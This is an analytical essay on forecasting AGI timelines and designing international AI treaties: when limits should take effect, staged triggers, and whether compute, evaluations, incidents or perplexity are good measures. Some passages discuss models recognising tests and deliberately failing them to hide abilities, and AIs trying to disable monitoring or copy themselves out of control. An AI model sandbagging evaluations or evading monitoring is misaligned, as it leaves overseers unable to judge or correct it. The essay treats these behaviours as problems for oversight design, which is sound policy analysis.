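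A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's motive. If that second executive instead said AGI was more than three years away, the reader's estimate should fall from 30% to 18%. In 2025, Kokotajlo published later dates even though they made the case for a pause less urgent. Narayanan's concession that a company may soon automate its own research is stronger evidence for the same reason. Amodei's call to slow down is harder to interpret, because slowing down could cost Anthropic money, but calling for it also signals to customers that the product is very powerful.

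Spending is sometimes better evidence than talk. Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as an informed bet by people who stand to lose from being wrong. But a data centre can pay for itself if AI merely sells well, so the investment is evidence of confidence in demand for AI and only weak evidence about AGI. Executives are also mostly investing other people's money, so they have less to lose if they are wrong.

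Legal filings are another partial check, since investors can sue a company that misleads them. But the line Cotra quotes from Anthropic's filing, about dramatic acceleration, is worded so cautiously that it would be hard to prove false, and it can serve as both a warning and an advertisement.

None of this bears on whether an argument is right. Anyone who multiplies the same doubling time by the same number of doublings gets the same answer, whatever their interests or views. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found nearly the same doubling times, and METR's funding doesn't affect that result. Pointing out that Jensen Huang sells chips is a good reply to his claim that "AGI has arrived", which he asserted without much support, but it would not refute a trend shown in a graph.

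Arguments that depend on private data are hard to judge because readers can't check the evidence and have to trust those who have seen it. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted its report and whether the conclusions depended on what was missing. It used that right, and disclosed that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. This is far better than a company's unsupported word, but readers still rely on METR's judgement, and METR needs the companies' cooperation to do this kind of work again. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose future they predict.

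### How much trust each group has earned

For the next year or two of benchmark results, the recent trend deserves the most weight. Mechanical extrapolation was competitive with every group in the 2022 tournament, and on METR's tests the recent trend has predicted results better than the older, slower one. The median of a large expert panel is a good second source if the reader shifts it somewhat earlier. *AI 2027* has also done well over this horizon. Superforecasters have been excellent on politics and economics, but on AI they have the weakest scored record of any expert group.

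Company heads' forecasts deserve less weight than their access to unreleased models would suggest. They know what their systems can do in the laboratory, but when they predict effects on jobs, their dates are better read as the earliest plausible ones. Sceptics have predicted effects on jobs better than they have predicted test results. Narayanan's emphasis on slow adoption fits the employment data so far, but the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 expected people to stay more efficient than AI, and GPT-6 Astra overtook people within six months. Most sceptics have also made few predictions that anyone could score, which protects their reputations but gives little evidence that they forecast well, though Marcus, to his credit, has offered a bet on AGI by the end of 2029.

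Nobody has earned much trust on AGI itself, because no forecast of its arrival has yet come true. Near-term results offer some help. In 2022 the experts expected the Olympiad gold to take eight years, and it took three. That miss is a good reason to give early AGI dates more probability than the 2026 panel did. If the panel's median of 2050 were wrong in the same proportion, AGI would come in about 2035, but I would not adopt that date as a new median because the calculation applies the tournament's worst miss, on a task with checkable answers, to something much broader.

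One question in the tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Most of today's short-timeline forecasts will have come true or failed by the time the organisers can score the question.

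## How early a treaty should take effect when the date is unknown

Governments that want a treaty have to decide when its limits begin while well-informed people still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. The decision depends on how likely dangerous AI is to arrive soon, how much harm late limits would allow, what drawbacks early limits would have, and how much time states need to respond to a warning.

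### When limits are worth imposing now

Let p be the chance that dangerous AI arrives within three years, L the loss if limits come too late, and C the cost of limits imposed too soon. If the limits prevent the loss, they save p × L on average, so imposing them now is worth it when

L ÷ C > 1 ÷ p

Someone who puts p at 60% should want limits now if the loss would be more than 1.7 times the cost, while someone who puts p at 10% should want them only if it would be more than 10 times the cost. They disagree about acting now only when the loss would be between 1.7 and 10 times the cost. If it would be 50 times the cost, both should support immediate limits, and if it would only equal the cost, neither should.

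Someone who thinks that losing control of AI would kill most people will put L/C far above 10, so it hardly matters to them whether the chance is 60% or 10%. Someone who thinks the worst likely result is a costly cyberattack may put L/C below 1.7. Many arguments that seem to be about dates are probably about L.

The calculation assumes that both people use the same L and C, that governments incur C whether or not the danger arrives, that they must decide now, and that the limits always work. If the limits instead remove only a share e of the loss, L/C has to exceed 1 ÷ (e × p).

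*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), gives a rough idea of what e might be. It models an AI company's progress from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 8% under a policy that puts far more computing power into safety research, so the policy removes about 89% of the risk. With e at 89%, the two bars rise only slightly, to 1.9 and 11. If limits removed half the risk, they would be 3.3 and 20.

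Under the same policy, customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years, and all of the value they would have got in the first two. A government that looks only two years ahead would therefore calculate a much larger C. Gan based the scenario's inputs on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the 89% is only illustrative.

### The asymmetry of costs

A common argument is that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues compare the two mistakes. If AI transforms the world in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and everyone will be able to see what went wrong. If it takes until 2050, governments will only have trained experts and built testing centres too soon, and they could use both in the meantime.

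Badly designed early rules, however, do harm that is easy to overlook because it is spread thinly and arrives late. Large companies can afford to comply, but start-ups may not be able to. Restrictions on open-source models concentrate power in a few firms, and restrictions on AI can weaken defences that rely on it. Nobody can count the inventions that people never attempt because of the rules. Sarma and colleagues add that the asymmetry argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any precaution, because its supporters can always point to a possible catastrophe.

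The asymmetry argument is strong for cheap preparations and much weaker for expensive prohibitions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a register of large data centres would cost 1 unit and prevent 20 units of loss if dangerous AI came within three years, while a ban on large training runs would cost 30 and prevent 100. The register is worth its cost if the chance of dangerous AI in that time is above 5%, so someone who puts the chance at 60% and someone who puts it at 10% should both support it. The ban is worth its cost only if the chance is above 30%, so only the first person should support it now.

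### The value of keeping options open

Governments can wait a year and decide again with better information. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced the idea that this flexibility has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the value of waiting with a forest that a government can preserve or clear for farming. Clearing is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much the forest's genetic material is worth. A government that waits can still clear the forest if the material turns out to be worth little. Clearing it now is therefore justified only if the gain exceeds the value of preserving the forest plus the value of what the government would learn by waiting. That second value is zero if no new information is coming.

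Both supporters and opponents of an early treaty can argue that waiting keeps options open. Supporters can argue for holding AI back because nobody can withdraw a system that has escaped control, while opponents can argue for delaying the treaty because nobody can recover the money and political effort spent on it.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how small the difference between acting now and waiting can be. In one example, ending a kind of pollution costs $2 billion and prevents an expected $2.5 billion of damage, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting at once. But waiting ten years to learn whether the pollution does a little harm or a lot is better by $87 million, because the government may learn that it doesn't need to spend the $2 billion. If the pollution takes twice as long to clear, acting at once is better by $162 million, so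 the case for acting before the harm is known grows stronger as the damage becomes more permanent.

Losing control of AI could cause permanent damage, which favours early limits. But the economist Charles Sims cautions that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best policy more than irreversible environmental damage does. Governments have a reason to delay adopting a policy if they would find it hard to repeal.

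How governments would learn also matters. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, in which a company scales up a technology and sees what happens, from learning by waiting, in which researchers study what already exists. Learning by doing is risky when nobody can reverse the scaling. In the paper's model, the best protection against the worst case is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. This suggests that governments should consider options between full speed and a complete halt. The model assumes that the regulator can observe how far the technology has advanced, but doing so would be a large part of the difficulty with AI.

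### Why people with different timelines could sign the same treaty

A conditional treaty is another way to keep options open. Its parties agree on the limits in advance, but the burdensome ones begin only when AI reaches the trigger. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, argues in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that people who disagree about timing can support the same commitment. Those who expect a dangerous ability soon expect the commitment to bring in strong safeguards soon, while those who think the ability is far off expect it to require little more than testing. Otto Barten made a similar case in TIME in 2024 for a treaty between countries that would not affect current AI or specialised systems such as climate models.

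With a perfect trigger, the argument is very strong, because governments would bear C only if the danger was coming and would never suffer L. Whatever the value of p, their expected burden would be lower than if they imposed limits now. It would also be lower than with no treaty whenever L is larger than C.

Real triggers can fail. If f is the chance that the trigger fails when the danger is real, a conditional treaty is better than immediate limits as long as

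L ÷ C < (1 − p × (1 − f)) ÷ (p × f)

The table gives the highest L/C at which each person should still prefer the conditional treaty. It assumes that the limits work if they begin in time and that there are no false alarms.

| Chance that the trigger fails | p = 60% | p = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7.7 | 91 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 46 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 19 |
| 100% | 1.7 | 10 |

If the loss would be 15 times the cost, the person who puts p at 10% should prefer a conditional treaty even if its trigger fails half the time. The person who puts p at 60% should prefer immediate limits even if the trigger fails only one time in ten. That person could still sign a conditional treaty, because one that works half the time is much better than none. So the two could both sign the same text, even though only one of them thinks it is the best option. The treaty's value also depends on how reliable the trigger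 is. In the bottom row the trigger always fails, so the treaty is worth nothing and the bars are the same as in the original calculation.

### How far below the danger to set the trigger

A trigger can fail by coming too late. Suppose the treaty measures an ability that doubles every d months, and states need g months to respond. The ability grows by a factor of 2^(g/d) while they respond, so the trigger must be set no higher than the danger level divided by that factor.

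| Time states need to respond | Ability doubles every 4 months | Ability doubles every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | 64 times below | 11 times below |
| 12 months | 8 times below | 3.3 times below |
| 6 months | 2.8 times below | 1.8 times below |

For example, suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can do software tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months and the response takes 24 months, the trigger would have to be set at 31-hour tasks, a length the best models passed in 2026. If the response takes six months, the trigger could be set at about 700 hours, or roughly four months of work, which no measured model has reached. The danger level here is hypothetical, and task length may be the wrong measure, but the ratio of danger level to trigger would be the same for any ability that doubles at the same rate.

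States can therefore set a later trigger if they prepare in advance. Much of a two-year response would be work that doesn't depend on the warning, such as passing laws, hiring inspectors and agreeing how to shut down a training run. If states finish that work beforehand, only the test, the decision and the shutdown remain. A later trigger is also more precise in one respect, because it tests abilities closer to the dangerous ones. If a treaty took effect at 31 hours, most observers would see a useful office assistant, and many would call it a false alarm.

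But a late trigger leaves less room for measurement error. The top of METR's error range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 times the bottom. That range is wider than the gap between trigger and danger in all but one cell of the table. States that want a margin under three need much better tests as well as trained inspectors.

The margin also depends on a growth rate that nobody can guarantee. If drafters plan for a 24-month response based on a seven-month doubling time, but the ability doubles every four months, they will have less than 14 months to respond. This is a good reason to plan for the faster rate. The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends a "buffer" for a related reason. Tests for dangerous abilities are usually easier than the real tasks, so it suggests acting when results show that the ability is near, before it is clearly present.

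Sarma and colleagues warn that if the shortest credible forecasts are right, many of the institutions they recommend won't be ready in time. They advise governments to start immediately with whatever they can do quickly.

### Racing, hiding and reopening the terms

Once a treaty has a trigger, each company has an incentive to get as much done as possible before anyone reaches it. It might bring forward its largest training runs or buy chips it doesn't yet need. If such a rush cut the doubling time from four months to three, a margin meant to last six months would last four and a half. The incentive is strongest if the limits exempt existing models, so drafters could apply the limits to those models too. They could also cap growth before the trigger, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, so that no company can gain much by rushing.

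A party can also hide how close it is. An AI may appear to lack an ability until someone gives it better instructions, extra training or more tools. The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore says testers should make a serious effort to get the best performance. A company that wants a low score has an incentive to make a weak effort, which doesn't require falsifying anything. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that researchers recommend outside evaluators because of this conflict of interest. These evaluators help only if they can test unreleased models.

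The parties may reopen the terms just as the trigger comes near. Anthropic has already withdrawn a conditional promise of its own. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was a set of if-then commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The third version, published on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), replaced the pause trigger with more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

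People disagree about how much the promise was worth. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, though he thinks breaking them openly is more honest than breaking them silently. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. He says this never required ironclad commitments, only that falling short would be embarrassing. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies that Anthropic presented the policy as unconditional, and could have written from the start that it depended on other companies doing the same.

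The episode is strong evidence against relying on one company's promise, but weaker evidence against a treaty, because a treaty could bind the competitors Anthropic cited as its reason. However, a state whose company was about to reach the trigger would face the same temptation, and it could cite any country that had not joined. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat this as a general problem in regulation, since a regulator may lose the incentive to follow through once the technology has advanced. Of the policies with the best worst-case protection in their model, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon.

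Thresholds go out of date, so drafters can't solve the problem by forbidding amendments. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to review thresholds at least once a year, and one to review them as often as every couple of months. As a compromise, a treaty could let a simple majority tighten the trigger quickly but require two thirds of the parties and a six-month delay to loosen it. However, some states will refuse to join a treaty that others can tighten without their consent.

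### The trigger that never fires

A condition can also be so vague that nobody agrees it has been met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has now met, or nearly met, the conditions people might have written in 2020, and that companies should pause as if they had promised to, but it concedes that readers could dispute whether AI has met them. In a treaty, that dispute alone could delay the response until it was too late.

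The same history can also be read as a case against pausing at every milestone, because some that would have sounded alarming in 2020 turned out to be harmless. Both readings support writing conditions that describe the danger itself as closely as possible. Barten's proposal, by contrast, leaves the condition vague. It would halt unsafe training when AI gets "too close to loss of control" and let national AI safety institutes decide when that is. Expert judgement is better than a badly chosen numerical threshold, but institutes that answer to rival governments could argue for years about what counts as "too close".

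The burden of proof may matter as much as the wording. Scholefield and colleagues contrast the researcher Luca Righetti, who wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide evidence that it is safe. An uncertain result delays the limits if states must prove danger before they can act, but brings them into force if developers must prove safety. Most results will be uncertain with present testing methods, so this choice could decide when the treaty takes effect.

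### Report, inspect, pause

No single trigger level works well both for allowing time to prepare and for justifying a pause, because the first requires an early trigger and the second a late one. Staged triggers set a separate level for each. The table continues the invented example in which danger begins when models can do tasks a working year long, and each margin is sized for a four-month doubling time. The dates are counted from September 2026, when models could do 40-hour tasks.

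| Stage | Duty that begins | Trigger | Date if tasks double every 4 months | Date if they double every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report | Companies report large training runs and test results | 31 hours | Already passed | Already passed |
| Inspect | Inspectors enter data centres and run their own tests | 250 hours | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| Pause | States suspend the largest training runs | 700 hours | January 2028 | early 2029 |
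| Danger level | | 2,000 hours | July 2028 | December 2029 |

A false alarm at the first stage creates some paperwork. By the time a pause is due, inspectors have been at work for months, and six months' notice may be enough. Drafters who assume the fast growth rate also get extra time if growth is slower, though the pause then begins almost a year before the danger.

AI may skip a stage, because abilities can jump within a few months, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did between July and September 2026. If one new model could pass two triggers at once, the treaty should impose the duties of both stages immediately, and inspectors should already have a legal right of entry. Some proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review also have three levels. They require oversight above the first, allow development only in a joint international laboratory above the second, and ban all development above the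 third.

The best time to pause also depends on what researchers do during the pause. Gan points out that later safety research may be more productive and more applicable to the dangerous models, but a late pause cannot undo risks already taken. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be 57 times as dangerous as a limit of about 1% a month allows. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, the danger would halve every 2.9 months, and the model would meet the limit after about 17 months.

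Gan sets the longest acceptable delay at a year, since a rival would need about that long to catch up. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the total with the delay is 30 months. The company can keep to both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and even that may not be enough, because the company also needs computing power for development. If the rival joins the treaty and inspectors can confirm that it has paused too, much of the reason for the one-year limit disappears. A pause among all the leading countries can therefore start later or last longer than a pause by one country alone.

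### Default dates

With a default date, a duty takes effect even if the parties never agree that AI has reached the trigger. For example, inspections could begin on 1 January 2029 unless a panel had started them sooner. This keeps a vague condition or a deadlocked panel from delaying the duty indefinitely, and it removes much of the benefit of hiding results.

The two camps may find it easier to agree on such a date than on a median forecast. The imaginary forecasters A and B, whose 10% years were only a year apart, could both accept inspections that start within two years. They would find it much harder to agree on a default date for a pause, because B would see it as an expensive ban that would probably start years too early. It makes more sense to set default dates for reporting and inspection, and to let the pause depend on evidence.

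Dates can also keep negotiations moving. Scholefield and colleagues describe framework conventions, treaties that set general aims and leave the details to later agreements called protocols. They cite legal scholars who recommend listing the protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each. Other researchers doubt that any treaty will come soon enough, because the United States and China are rivals and ratification is slow. The default duties need to be detailed enough to work without the protocols in case states miss the timetable.

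### Lifting the limits after a false alarm

False alarms matter most to people who expect AGI late. If p is 10% and a trigger has a 30% chance of firing when no danger is coming, false alarms add 27% of C to the expected cost of the treaty. At p = 60%, they add 12%. A way to end a mistaken pause quickly would therefore do more to persuade sceptics than a slightly higher threshold.

It would also strengthen the case for acting early. Pindyck considers what happens when a government can recover part of a policy's cost by reversing it. In the pollution example, waiting was better by $87 million, but on these figures acting at once becomes the better choice if the government can later recover more than about three quarters of the $2 billion. The cost of a pause on training is also partly recoverable. The chips can serve customers during the pause and still exist afterwards, but the companies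 don't get back the time, and a country that paused alone might not regain its lead.

Some proposals would prohibit development above a certain level until adequate safety methods exist. Without a definition of "adequate", such a ban could last indefinitely. An automatic expiry date would prevent that, but a state that wanted to resume training could then end the pause by blocking its renewal. The rule for lifting a pause could instead depend on why the model scored highly. If inspectors found that it had memorised the test, a simple majority could end the pause within thirty days. If the score was genuine, the pause would continue until the panel had approved specific safeguards, with a vote every six months that required two thirds to end it early. Reporting and inspection would continue in either case, so that states would not have to rebuild them before the next pause.

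## What a trigger should measure

Any rule for starting or lifting a pause needs a measurement that rival governments will accept. A good measurement can be verified by outsiders, gives enough warning, is hard for companies to game, and keeps its meaning as AI methods change. No candidate does well on all four criteria.

### "AGI" as a contract term

The most obvious trigger is AGI itself. For years, Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership included a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI but didn't specify who would measure it or how.

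By 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Auditors can check profits, and the figure doesn't depend on how OpenAI builds its models. But the test was what the systems *could* earn, which is a forecast and doesn't appear in any accounts. Profits already earned would be a late signal, as other economic data are, and a company can hold them down by spending more.

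In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies dropped the clause on 27 April 2026, and Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 however far the technology advances. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud prompted the new talks. When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" about four months after the clause was dropped, Microsoft's rights no longer depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

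Two companies with billions of dollars at stake replaced the word "AGI" with a profit figure, then added a panel, and finally settled for fixed dates. Treaty drafters who used the word would face the same difficulty, and their governments could also abandon the condition once it became inconvenient.

The incentives under a treaty would be different, though. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so the panel's job was to stop it from declaring too early. A company that reaches a treaty's trigger has to stop training, and its government may lose a lead over rivals, so the panel would have to catch parties that declare too late or never. That is harder because those parties hold the evidence. Microsoft and OpenAI could also have settled a mistake with money, but money would not help governments that had failed to stop a dangerous system.

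### Training compute and how a fixed limit loosens

Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26. Scholefield and colleagues give the usual reasons, which are that more compute tends to produce a more capable model and that compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find large data centres, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and engineers can count operations. Compute also gives earlier warning than any other candidate, because a developer can calculate the total before training begins.

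Its great weakness is that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that amount falls by a factor of r each year, a fixed limit becomes ten times too lax after

years = log(10) ÷ log(r)

If a limit is ten times too lax, a developer can stay under it and still build a model that would have needed ten times the limit when drafters set it.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a fixed limit is ten times too lax |
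| --- | --- |
| Twofold | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years |
| Ninefold | just over 1 year |

The middle row is close to the rate of 2.8-fold a year that Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI now uses a broader method, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks with records of their training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from better software. The last row assumes that efficiency gains come twice as fast as in the middle row. That may be more accurate for some companies today, if better methods explain most of the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic.

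Even at the threefold rate, the ability that needed 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order would now need about 4 × 10^24, which is also below the EU's line. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released this year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that a rule based only on that threshold had failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

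"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN thinks the disclosure is bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon train dangerous models. In the same training time, a developer needs only a tenth as many machines to reach 10^25 FLOP as to reach 10^26. A lower threshold would therefore require inspectors to find much smaller sites, and it would also cover many harmless models.

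The disclosure also shows that compute is hard to verify without a company's records. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used.

A treaty could lower its limit automatically. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP in 2027 and fell threefold each year, it would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2029. The parties could vote to change the schedule, but if they deadlocked, the limit would keep falling, whereas a fixed limit would become laxer as training grew more efficient. The schedule would still depend on a guess about future efficiency gains.

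It would also miss much of the computing that developers do after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The next stage is usually reinforcement learning. Drafters can add the operations from both stages together, though Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement about whether they should. Inference, the computing a finished model does each time someone uses it, is harder to include. On some mathematics tests, letting a model do a hundred times as much computing per question raises its score from about 20% to 80% without changing its training total. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing laws around pretraining just as companies turned to other ways of improving their models.

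Compute is therefore best used to screen for developers that inspectors should visit. Compute alone can't show that a model is dangerous, and a low count no longer shows that it is safe.

### What a test result proves

Capability evaluations measure the danger more directly. Scholefield and colleagues discuss Luca Righetti's argument that failing a dangerous-capability test is good evidence that a model is safe from that particular risk, but passing is only weak evidence of danger. A model that can't answer hard questions about biology probably can't help a novice make a biological weapon. But a model that answers them all might still be little help, because the novice would have to do the laboratory work.

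Righetti would start from a result that would convince policymakers and work backwards to a practical test. One example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts do better at a dangerous task with the AI's help than without it. If the group with AI help did far better, few governments could dismiss the result. But such trials take time, and testers would have to use harmless substitutes for the most dangerous steps. These trials make more sense as evidence for a pause than as a routine check on every new model.

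Inferring that a model is safe because it failed a test also requires assuming that it tried. Leading models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and a model that did might hide an ability. Suppose testers think there is a 40% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability 95% of the time if the model tries, and a model without the ability never passes. If the model fails, they should lower their estimate to 3%. If a capable model would hold back in 30% of tests, they should lower it only to 18%.

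A model that recognizes a test can fail it on purpose, but it can't fake a working program or a correct proof, so a high score on such tasks is good evidence of ability even if the model recognized the test. It is therefore safer for a treaty to impose duties when a model passes than to lift them when a model fails. Before accepting a failure, testers could train the model briefly on similar tasks or try to make the test look like ordinary use, though neither method would reliably expose a model that was deliberately hiding an ability.

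Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations can't yet act as a "certification" of safety. Small changes to a prompt's wording can shift the score a good deal, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Two honest teams could reach different results, so a treaty would need to specify who runs the test, how many attempts the model gets and what tools it can use.

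Tests also go out of date. Sarma and colleagues recommend new questions every month, test items that a program generates on the spot, and private question sets with strict limits on access. A treaty that named one benchmark would probably stop being useful within a couple of years. A better treaty would describe the ability to be measured and name a body to write the tests. Private tests are politically difficult because a government whose company fails an inspection will want to see the questions. Inspectors from several countries could review the questions together, and the body could publish each one after using it.

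### How much of AI research AI does

If governments tracked the share of AI research done by AI, they would learn of faster progress before most of its effects appeared. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make a government revise plans based on a distant AGI date: AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. A treaty would need to define both signs much more precisely.

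For example, the first sign doesn't include a success rate, which could change the date it is met by almost a year. If "several weeks" means two working weeks and task length doubles every four months, AI would reach that length on tidy tasks at 50% success in about January 2027. Starting from METR's spring measurement at 80% success, AI would reach it on the same kind of tasks in about December 2027.

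The second sign is harder to define because "half of research" could refer to tasks, hours, code or results. Suppose a laboratory has 80 tasks that would take a person an hour each and 20 that would take 16 hours each. If AI does all the short ones, it has done 80% of the tasks but only 20% of the work measured in human hours.

Real figures differ in the same way. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic credited Claude in May with 80% of the code it merged into its software. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Anthropic's figure is above RAND's 50% line and OpenAI's is just below it, but they measure different things, so they don't show which company is closer to automating research. METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration is a third kind of measure. AI could account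 for most of a speed-up while people still made nearly all the important decisions.

A treaty might do better to measure how much a company's research would slow if it lost its AI systems. This is closer to the danger, which is that progress will outrun human oversight. The slowdown is difficult to measure without removing the systems, and METR's experience shows that few engineers would agree to that. Inspectors could still require a company to run a small part of its research without AI for a few weeks each year, although the company would have little reason to assign its best people to it.

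Outsiders can't verify any version of this indicator without access to the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company with access comparable to its own risk assessors'. That could make the numbers credible if the company can't redact the most important evidence, as it did in METR's report.

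A treaty would also change companies' incentives when they report how much of their code AI writes. A high share now impresses investors. If a high share triggered a pause, a company could have a person sign off on each result and report the work as human. Past figures are therefore a poor guide to how honestly companies would report under a treaty.

### Waiting for an incident

Governments can agree more easily on serious incidents because they have already happened. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. An AI treaty could count events such as a system copying itself outside its developer's control, or a cyberattack by AI that shut down a hospital. These events would mean much the same in 2035 as they do now, regardless of how developers had built the system or how little compute they had used.

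An incident trigger can come too late. It works only if a smaller accident precedes the disaster, and a system that could defeat human control might not cause one. If only half of disasters followed a warning incident, the trigger would miss at least the other half. Years without an incident are therefore weak evidence that the next model is safe. Near misses give earlier warning, so drafters could count cases in which an AI tried to disable its monitoring, even if it failed.

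Companies are usually the first to know about near misses, and they would report fewer if each report could lead to a pause. A treaty could require only an inspection after an honest report and reserve heavier penalties for concealment. Drafters should also avoid using a simple count of minor incidents as a trigger, because the count would triple if AI use tripled and the systems stayed equally safe.

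### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed another measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on shared limits that use it.

Suppose a model predicts the next three words of a sentence one at a time, and gives the words that actually come next probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

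*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity on its main evaluation data fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers promise not to cross a common limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough, but he named neither a first limit nor a date (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called more broadly for limits on superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They would let the limits loosen as safety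 methods and people's own abilities improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because a perplexity limit doesn't loosen as pretraining becomes more efficient. If a new method lets a developer train an equally good text predictor with a third of the operations, the compute total falls but the perplexity stays the same. Inspectors with access to the model could also calculate its perplexity themselves on text the developer had never seen.

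Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The table shows the evidence, from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

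| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. Across three versions of Claude Sonnet, scores rose from 130 to 140 while loss barely changed. A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too.

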